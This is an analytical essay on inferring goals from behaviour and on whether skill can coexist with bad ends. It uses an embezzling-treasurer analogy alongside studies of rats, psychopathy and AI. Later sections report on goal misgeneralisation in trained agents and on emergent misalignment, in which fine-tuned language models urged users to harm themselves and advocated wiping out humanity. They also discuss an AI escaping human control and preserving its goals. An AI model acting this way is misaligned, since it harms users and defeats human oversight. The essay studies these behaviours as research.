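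A sensible explanation will usually be longer. If the trustee thinks the treasurer wants a clinic but trusts her suppliers too much, he also has to say which suppliers she overtrusts and by how much. Psychologists have found, for example, that thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need many details like this.

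Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim about sensible explanations but leave it as a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation took a single symbol. The point about reversed signs is better supported, because it requires only that the language can express a reversal briefly.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that these assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

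Research on inferring rewards has mostly tried different assumptions about how people choose. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the program concludes that they wanted the result. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. In newer work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, a program learns the planner, either by starting from noisy rationality and adjusting to fit a person's systematic errors, or by training on examples. Starting from noisy rationality helps with the perverse treasurer, since she is about as far from noisily rational as a planner can be. But it helps only because the researchers chose that starting point.

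Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is playing confidently. She wants the money if she calls because her cards will probably win, and she wants to flatter Bob if she ignores her cards and calls because his manner convinces her that he will win. Someone who could read her reasoning and knew what each step stood for could tell which she wanted. For the same reason, the trustee would learn a lot from the treasurer's private notes.

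### How people work out what others want

People infer one another's ends all the time, and infants under a year old already seem to expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that we do this by running our understanding of planning in reverse. We ask how likely someone would be to act this way if she had a certain goal, and combine the answer with how likely she was to have that goal in the first place:

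P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate the first term on the right, Baker and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × V). Here V is how good the action is for reaching the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If V is 3 higher for one action than for another, a β of 0.5 makes the better action about 4.5 times as likely, and a β of 2 makes it about 400 times as likely.

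This formula excludes the perverse planner only because β is positive. If β could be negative, reversing the signs of both β and V would leave every probability the same, and the ambiguity would return.

In the experiments, people watched animated dots move through simple mazes and were told the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals. One maze had a wall with a gap. When an alien went round the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. In the first experiment, 16 people judged where the alien was going at that moment. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been going earlier. In the third, 23 people saw an alien make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point.

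Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with three versions of their model and with a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What people judged | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Goal with a possible stop on the way | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
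| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best version matches people closely in each experiment, though which version is best varies. The simple rule does almost as well in the first two experiments. It does worst in the third, where the alien's earlier detours matter. The results are good evidence that people consider the efficiency of a whole path. They don't show that people would judge a treasurer correctly, because Baker and colleagues measured agreement with human judgements in a setting where everyone knew the possible goals.

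The three versions also explain the same detour differently. If the alien can have only one fixed goal, a detour has to be a bad choice of route. If its goal can change, it may have changed its mind, and if it can make stops, it may have taken the detour to reach one. So how incompetent the alien looks depends on which goals the observer considers.

All three versions assume that the alien knows the maze. Under the same assumption, Williams's drinker, who mistakes petrol for gin, would seem to want petrol. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extends the approach to infer beliefs and desires together. This allows for such mistakes but gives the observer more explanations to choose between.

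### Two padded invoices

The trustee can reason about the treasurer in the same way. Suppose he begins with a probability of 0.9 that she is honest but careless and 0.1 that she is embezzling skilfully. He thinks that any given invoice has a 0.05 chance of being padded if she is careless and a 0.5 chance if she is embezzling. After he finds one padded invoice, the probability that she is embezzling is

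(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

The effect of a second padded invoice is easier to follow using odds. The odds that she is embezzling start at 1 to 9. A padded invoice is ten times as likely if she is embezzling as if she is not, so each one multiplies the odds by ten. The odds become 10 to 9 after one invoice and 100 to 9 (a probability of about 0.92) after two.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on what he assumed:

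- *His starting point.* If he had thought there was only a 0.01 chance that she was embezzling, two padded invoices would bring him to about 0.5.
- *Independence.* If both invoices came from one dishonest builder whom she trusts, missing the first makes her likely to miss the second. If the second is then equally likely whether she is careless or embezzling, it tells him nothing new and he should stay at 0.53.
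- *Her skill.* A skilful embezzler hides her tracks. If she would leave a visibly padded invoice only 5% of the time, the invoices are no evidence against her, and he should stay at 0.1.
- *The invoices he left out.* A clean invoice is evidence of honesty, because it has a 0.95 chance if she is careless and a 0.5 chance if she is embezzling. If he checked ten invoices and found two padded and eight clean, the probability of embezzling is only about 0.06.
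- *The explanations he considered.* Perhaps her assistant is the thief. No number of invoices can lead him to an explanation that he never put on the list.

The assumption about her skill matters most here, because it is an assumption about her planner. The trustee can't first work out from the invoices what she wants and then judge how good she is at getting it, because what he can infer from them about her aims depends on how competent he assumes she is.

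### Changing the result or the route to it

The trustee could change her situation and see what she does, rather than wait for more invoices. Psychologists do this with animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or merely from habit. Outcome devaluation makes the food worth less to the rat. Contingency degradation changes whether pressing produces the food, typically by delivering it just as often when the rat doesn't press.

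*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical devaluation procedure. Rats learn one action that earns grain pellets and another that earns sucrose pellets. The experimenters let each rat eat its fill of one food for an hour, then test it for ten minutes with both actions available but neither earning food. If the actions still produced food, a rat might cut back on one only after tasting the food and finding it no longer wanted it. Without food, the rat has to rely on its memory of which action earned which food.

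*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports such a test on three groups of rats given different drug treatments. During five minutes without rewards, all three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other lever, so they were pressing to get particular foods. The difference in pressing was much larger than chance would explain (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001), and the drug treatments did not significantly affect it.

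*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports a test that changed how rats could get food but not the food's value, though it wasn't a standard degradation test. Rats that had learned to press a lever for pellets could now also poke their noses into a hole, which produced pellets twice as often. Eight rats that had received only salt water poked more and more as the session went on. They didn't press the lever significantly less, but pressing still produced food, so this isn't evidence that they failed to notice the change. A stricter test would have stopped the lever from producing food.

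Not all rats adjust. In *Stimulus control of habits*, experimenters made rats ill after they ate sucrose pellets, and the rats came to eat far fewer of them. Yet in the unrewarded test they pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked the pellets. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats that had learned to dislike the food checked the food tray only 0.39 times as often as before, compared with 1.09 times for the controls. But some of those treated with amphetamine kept pressing the lever as much as ever. An observer who saw only the lever pressing would have concluded that they still wanted the food. The treasurer might likewise be paying the builder because she has paid him every month for six years, without thinking about what the payment achieves.

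The trustee can apply the same idea by making changes that would matter to an embezzler but not to a careless treasurer, or the other way round.

| Change | If she is honest but careless | If she is embezzling |
|---|---|---|
| He gives her a list of normal building prices | She starts to query padded invoices | She goes on paying them, or pads them less |
| The bank pays the builder's money into an account that she can't draw on | She goes on paying padded invoices | She stops, or finds another way to take the money |

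This is much better evidence than a third padded invoice, but an embezzler can fake it. If she guesses why the trustee has sent her a price list, she will start querying invoices, just as an honest treasurer would. The rat experiments don't have this weakness, because a rat doesn't know why its food has changed.

It doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do after any such change. A rat that loved grain only when it was full, and always avoided what it loved, would behave like an ordinary rat. We ignore this possibility because we assume that rats aren't like that, which seems safe.

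### Programs that learned the wrong goal

Researchers can run cleaner tests on AI systems, because they can change the environment at will and know which goal they were training for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. In a video game called CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

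They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so nobody could have told from watching which one the agent had learned. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a different kind of agent learned to go for the coin after practising on the changed levels without any reward information.

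Moving the coin ruled out one explanation, but the agent might still have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the program that estimates the value of a situation gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall. One part of the program fitted "go right" and another fitted "reach the wall", so looking inside the program didn't reveal one goal that both parts shared.

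A means can also take the place of an end. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction precise. For a small grid, they calculated how probable a path would be if the program were seeking some square, and how probable if it were merely following fixed rules. This is the same kind of comparison as the trustee's. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a program that reliably went to the wrong square was seeking a goal, and a 0.07 probability for one that got lost from a new starting point. The method needs a list of every possible goal, and they accept that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

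Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, lack of skill explains the failure, and we needn't suppose that the agent has a different goal. In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it. Because it was skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, it lost far more points than it would have by acting at random. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill.

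Another of their examples is harder to classify. They showed a language model ten sample conversations about sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for the unknown values and then gave the answer. When they asked the model for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues say its goal was to ask at least one question before answering, but one could equally say that it had the right goal and misunderstood when to ask. Their definition doesn't distinguish between these descriptions, because it counts as a goal any task that the behaviour performs well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that task.

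### Systematic and random errors

An embezzler's errors should all favour her, whereas a careless treasurer's should go both ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a similar idea to study how AI models fail. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose three treasurers each handle the same invoice four times:

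| Overpayments in dollars | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, −200, 200, −200 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 100, 300, 100, 300 | 200 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The first two treasurers have errors of the same size, but only the first is draining the charity.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

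Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but equally consistent or less so on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average its actions if it can't undo them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The evidence is limited. They could measure bias only because each task had a known correct answer, and they think the training goals for these tasks were about right. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. The models they tested were also well behind the best ones by the end of 2026.

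Bias is also an unreliable sign of a bad end, because a person with a fixed false belief makes the same mistake every time. A treasurer who wrongly thinks that builders charge 20% tax will overpay all of them by the same proportion, despite good intentions. An embezzler may vary the amounts she takes so that nobody notices a pattern. The division describes the pattern of the errors well, but the trustee still needs the price list or the new bank account to find out what caused it.

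### Scoring the goal, the plan and the action

An observer has more evidence when an agent writes down its plan. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an AI agent's goal, plan and actions separately. They use several language models as judges. One assesses whether the result satisfies the user's goal, another whether the plan was good, and another whether the agent followed it. Others assess things such as tool choice and wasted steps. An agent that faithfully follows a bad plan will score well for following it but poorly for the plan itself.

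They tested the judges on records of an AI research assistant in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together the judges caught 267 (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). A single general-purpose judge caught at most 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%). These figures don't include false alarms, but they suggest that asking separately about each place a fault can occur works better than asking one judge to find every fault.

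The method works less well for agents that don't write down their plans. Jia and colleagues had to leave out the judges of planning for one such programming agent. More importantly, "goal" here means what the user asked for. The scores can reveal that an agent has departed from its instructions, but someone else has to evaluate the instructions. None of the judges assesses whether the user's goal was a good one, so an agent that skilfully helped a treasurer to embezzle would get full marks.

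### How much depends on the observer

All these methods begin with somebody's list of possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness therefore shows only how well the observer's model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. In their example, a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path fits all three. If every path leads to the same place, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing that place perfectly. If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing.

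Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than guessing, though other programs or other ways of reading the networks might have succeeded.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer supplies the descriptions, but some descriptions are worse than others because they lead to false predictions. "She wants the money" and "she wants the comfort that money buys" may both fit everything the treasurer does, and the trustee doesn't need to choose between them. But "she is careless" and "she is stealing" predict different reactions to a price list. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

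They also describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that addresses part of the trustee's problem. It first measures what an agent can do, then how fully the agent uses that ability for a given goal. The trustee could find out how well the treasurer checks invoices when her aim is clear, such as when a builder is working on her own house. If she spots every overcharge there but misses those to the charity, he can no longer explain the padded invoices by a lack of skill. She may still be honest, since many people are less careful with other people's money than with their own.

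## Whether skill and good ends can come apart

The trustee measures the treasurer's skill on her own house, then asks what she does with that skill at work. This assumes that her skill and her aims can vary separately, as does the example of the competent embezzler in the table. Some philosophers deny this assumption and hold that a person with a bad end must also be reasoning badly.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

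Aristotle accepts part of the assumption. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that cleverness, or skill at reaching any end, is praiseworthy if the end is noble. If the end is bad, cleverness is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation and "ruthless" in another version, *The Intellectual Virtues*. Aristotle even grants that a clever bad man who achieves his aim has "deliberated correctly", although what he has gained is a great evil.

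Aristotle denies that someone who skillfully pursues bad ends could be practically wise. Reasoning about action starts from a premise about what is best, and he thinks only a good person can see the right one, because wickedness causes us "to be deceived about the starting-points of action".

If practical wisdom includes a correct grasp of what is good, then by definition the embezzler can't have it. But the claim that vice *causes* people to misjudge what is worth doing is psychological, and could be false. Aristotle says that pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do, but not beliefs about the angles of a triangle, so greed should not affect the embezzler's arithmetic.

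Aristotle also explains how practical wisdom differs from skill. In a skill, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident. A bookkeeper who deliberately adds up a column wrongly may be excellent at adding, but nobody shows practical wisdom by deliberately acting unwisely. Good dispositions without understanding are no substitute for practical wisdom either. Children and animals can be naturally brave, but Aristotle compares having such dispositions without understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily.

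His account fits a miser who thinks wealth is the best thing in life. It fits the embezzler less well if she knows that the district needs a doctor, thinks the theft is wrong, and takes the money anyway. Aristotle discusses people who act against their own judgement, but they typically give in to an appetite and regret it later, whereas she plans for months and has no regrets.

### Vice without a mistake

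Candace Vogler argues in *Reasonably Vicious* that people like this need not be making any mistake in practical reasoning. She observes in her essay *Ordinary Evil* that philosophers usually trace wrongdoing to rashness, weakness of will or ignorance of some greater good. She thinks Thomas Aquinas's account of the seven capital vices, such as avarice and envy, describes people who have none of these faults.

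On this account, the capital vices concern things that really are good. Avaricious people pursue wealth, gluttons food, and proud people honour. Envious people are averse to the pain of seeing someone else's good as an obstacle to their own. People cultivate these vices through habit, and doing so takes strength of will. They also order their means to their ends, as when someone deceives people to defraud them and defrauds them to get rich.

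Aquinas could still say that the wicked miscalculate, because they give up eternal happiness with God for something that won't last. Vogler argues that this verdict depends on the theology. Without it, we can't assume that everyone has an ultimate end that virtue would serve. In a short statement published by the University of Chicago (2002), she concludes that acting from a capital vice "need betray no defect of practical reason".

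Vogler agrees that vicious people miss out on good things, such as the trust of their friends, but argues that the habits that put these things out of reach also weaken the desire for them. If we tell an envious woman that she should support justice because it would make everyone better off, we give her a reason to oppose it, since other people's well-being pains her.

This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes to persuade the embezzler not to steal by appealing only to her own ends. It is weaker against a value-based theorist, who thinks the patients' needs give her a reason not to steal regardless of what she wants. That theorist can accept that she chooses her means perfectly but still say her practical reasoning is defective, because she gives the patients' needs no weight.

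### Wanting as seeing something good

Aquinas also held that people pursue things only because they see them as good in some way, a view philosophers call "the guise of the good". It suggests that a bad end is a kind of error, which the person would give up if they saw clearly.

Whether it has this consequence depends on how much good the person must see. In a modest version, she need only see *something* good in what she wants, as Anscombe required of the man who wants a saucer of mud. The embezzler can do that without error, since Aquinas counted the pleasant and the useful, along with the fitting, as ways of being good.

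A stronger version requires her to see the theft as the best thing to do, all things considered. If it isn't the best, she is mistaken. But people often seem to do what they think is worse, like the man who pursues an affair he believes he ought to give up. Milton's Satan goes further and says "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe replied that even he must be able to say what is good about that, and suggested that it was the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Anscombe's reply defends the modest version, but it doesn't show that Satan must think rebellion best.

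Even if the stronger version is true, the embezzler is mistaken about what is worth having, not about how to get it, and can still be very skilled at getting it. The view would cast doubt on whether skill can be combined with bad ends only if becoming better at finding means also tended to correct mistakes about what is good.

### Are psychopaths good at means?

Psychopaths are the standard human example of skill without morality. Wonderly reports in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they typically score at least average on intelligence tests and that many are good at manipulating others. Clinicians usually diagnose them with a checklist of 20 traits, each scored from 0 to 2. A total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about 4. The traits include lack of remorse, but also impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so some bad planning is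 part of the definition of psychopathy in this research.

In 1987, Joseph Newman and colleagues tested psychopaths with a card game, which Jurjako and Malatesti describe in detail in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (2016). Each player started with ten chips and could play as many cards as he liked from a pack of 100. A face card or an ace won him a chip, and any other card lost him one. The chance of losing rose by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until he could no longer win. Someone who stops after 40 or 50 cards should have about 30 chips, and someone who plays the whole pack will have none. Psychopaths tended to keep playing longer than other people as their losses mounted.

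They also did worse on other tasks of this kind. In a maze that David Lykken devised in 1957, players chose among four levers at each of 20 points. One lever was right, and one of the three wrong ones gave an electric shock. Psychopaths were slower to learn to avoid the shocks.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) infers that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. She starts from Kant's principle that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means in his power. The psychopathic players wanted to win but didn't learn from their losses, which they had to do to win. If she is right, psychopaths don't show that someone can reason well and be immoral, since their reasoning is faulty too.

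Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the means may not have been available to the players in the relevant sense. A colour-blind woman who fails a test because she can't see the red squares isn't irrational. The two leading explanations of how psychopaths play the card game are that they have trouble shifting their attention from what they are focused on, and that they don't register punishment emotionally in the usual way. On either explanation, they fail to take in the information that should make them stop. When players could see their total winnings and had to pause before each choice, psychopaths did as well as the others.

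That result supports Jurjako and Malatesti's view, though they think the question needs further experiments. It suggests that the players have faulty beliefs about the game, not that they fail to form the intentions that their ends and beliefs call for. Psychopaths may therefore be instrumentally coherent, but coherence is only part of reasoning well about means. A player who doesn't notice that his plan has stopped working is unskilled, even if he would act sensibly once he noticed.

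Jeanette Kennett, whose criticism Wonderly summarises, looks at life outside the laboratory and thinks psychopaths are at best rational about means in the short term. One may decide to become a professional athlete and then, on the same day, a doctor, without training for either. Another wanted beer on his way to a party but had forgotten his wallet. Instead of walking home for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. He is a poor example of skill used for a bad end, because his original end, getting beer, was harmless, and his way of pursuing it was cruel and stupid.

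Later research suggests that only some of the traits covered by the diagnosis are linked to such incompetence. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, reviewed the evidence for Newman's explanation and found a small to medium average effect. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants. Psychopathy was associated with slightly worse planning and self-control, but the deficits were linked to the impulsive and antisocial traits. People high in the interpersonal and emotional traits, such as boldness, showed no deficit and sometimes did better than others. Burghart and colleagues left out tasks with rewards and punishments, so their results don't bear directly on the card game.

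*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* did use such a task, in which participants had to change their responses when the rewarded choice changed. All the offenders had antisocial personality disorder. Those who were also psychopaths averaged 14.1 errors and those who weren't averaged 15.7, a difference well within chance, while non-offenders averaged 9.6. This again suggests that the problem is associated with antisocial behaviour in general. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) found no difference in performance between students with more and fewer psychopathic traits, although those with more traits scored lower on one measure of learning speed.

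Many of these studies recruited offenders, most of whom had been caught. An embezzler who plans well enough to escape notice is unlikely to be among them, so the studies probably underestimate how well callous people can plan.

The research also bears on Aristotle's claim that wickedness deceives people about what is good. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found only a small relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. Larsen cites this as a reason to doubt the view that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. Aristotle could answer that a person may give the right answers on a questionnaire without seeing them as reasons to do anything. This is possible, but then the deception wouldn't show in the person's beliefs about right and wrong, and it would be hard to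 distinguish from not caring.

### The orthogonality thesis

Human beings may be a misleading guide to whether skill and good ends can be separated, since their abilities and feelings develop together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), covers all possible agents. It holds that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any" final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. On this view, a very intelligent machine might have no final goal except making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi.

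Bostrom's argument draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, but he thinks the thesis could hold without it. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that torture is wrong, do motivate everyone who holds them. An agent might still have other desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation. Or suppose Parfit is right that some ends are irrational in themselves. An agent with such an end would not be fully rational, but it could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

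The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Given Bostrom's definition, the thesis is plausible. The General Problem Solver searched for steps towards whatever goal its programmers supplied, without checking whether the goal was worth reaching. More powerful methods might work differently, but it is hard to see why getting better at predicting consequences should by itself rule out any particular goal.

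Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how people use this definition. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) examines an argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that AI will become far more intelligent than people and escape their control. Its second is that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence like that of human beings, who can think about their goals as well as their means, while the second is plausible only if intelligence is merely instrumental. If "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, they say, at least one of them is doubtful.

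Müller and Cannon are right that the word needs a single meaning, but there are two ways to answer them. One is to keep the narrow meaning and say that skill at planning is enough for a machine to escape control. Someone trying to stop the machine is an obstacle to its goal, and it could predict and get around that obstacle without considering whether the goal is good. The other is to accept the general meaning but deny that thinking about a goal leads an agent to give it up. Gibbard's Caligula can consider whether to go on making people suffer, and decide that he should. Müller and Cannon need the further claim that sufficiently good reflection would change his mind, which depends on the disputed question of whether an end can be irrational in itself.

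Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that intelligent agents with bad ends are common, or that an agent with a bad end would keep that end as it became more skilled.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour and then check its abilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of about 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users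 in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

Domingues and colleagues tested whether ability survives such a change. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. They measured capability with science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following exercises. They also had other models judge whether each answer was "coherent", meaning only that it made sense as a reply. The table gives averages over the 13 sets. In the second column, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible change.

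| Model | Increase in bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

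Capability barely changed in six of the eight models, yet four of those six behaved markedly worse, so behaviour can worsen without a loss of ability. But Ministral, whose behaviour changed most, also lost the most capability, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on the capability tests, which used problems with definite answers, but far more of its ordinary answers in conversation stopped making sense.

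A misalignment rate alone can't show whether skill can exist without good ends, because the usual method discards incompetent answers before counting. Under the criteria given in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), an answer counts only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and falls outside the subject of the training. Any answer that meets these criteria will look fairly competent, however many others were gibberish.

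It is also unclear whether these models have acquired a bad end. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens something like an evil character that the model had already learned to imitate. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. They found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

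If Li and colleagues are right, a fine-tuned model is more like someone who carries a bad habit from one setting into similar ones than like an embezzler. Telling a user to electrocute himself is harmful, but it takes no planning. The experiments are good evidence that harmful behaviour and ability in tests can vary separately, but much weaker evidence that a model can skilfully pursue a bad end, because none of the measurements required it to work towards one over many steps.

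### How common and how stable the combination is

Estimates of how often emergent misalignment occurs depend heavily on the models and the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Domingues and colleagues, who used different training sets and a wider range of questions, found some increase in bad behaviour in 7 of 8 models. Because the researchers chose training data they expected to cause problems, neither figure measures how often ordinary training produces a capable model with bad ends.

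*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that the models mastered their training task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Because the same training produced the skill before the bad behaviour, developers have some chance of getting the skill without the bad behaviour.

Bostrom argues that a skilled agent will usually try to keep its final goal, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if its future self no longer wants to. An embezzler who feared that she might grow fond of the charity would have a reason to avoid meeting its patients. The argument applies equally to good ends. But it doesn't show that the agent will succeed in keeping its goal, and people often change in ways they didn't plan, as Kate did when she came to love her husband.

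Vice may also be self-defeating. In Vogler's account of Aquinas, envy destroys a person's ability to enjoy what she already has, so even a great improvement in her fortunes would bring her no enjoyment. Her life is worse as a result, but she has no motive to reform because she blames other people's good fortune. Envy need not make her less skilful at harming them.

The evidence from language models on this point conflicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that larger models became more severely misaligned (r = 0.67). The models that consistently became misaligned all had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Their two newest models changed least, although one, Qwen3.8-27B, may have changed little only because fine-tuning left much of its unusual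 design untouched. Both studies compare different models. To test whether a bad end lasts as skill grows, researchers would have to give a model a bad end and then follow that model as it became more capable.

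## How to judge a skilful agent with a bad end

The competent embezzler reasons coherently and plans well, but she is stealing from a charity. A person who both praises and condemns her may be judging different things, so the two judgments need not conflict. We judge her reasoning by whether her steps lead to her end, her act by what she does to other people, and her character by what she cares about. We can also ask how dangerous she is, meaning how much harm to expect from her. The table compares her with a clumsy embezzler and with an honest treasurer who makes a bad mistake.

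| | Bills the charity through a company she secretly owns | Writes herself cheques on the account the auditor reads | Signs a long lease on a building where no clinic can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Act | Wrong | Wrong | Careless at worst |
| Character | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Danger to the fund | High | Low | High |

The honest treasurer is a much better person than the clumsy thief and may still cost the charity more.

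### Her reasoning

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), calls instructions for reaching an end "imperatives of skill". He says that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are "of equal value" as means, because each serves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents don't know what ends their children will have, so they have them taught skills for all sorts of purposes but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which purposes are worth having.

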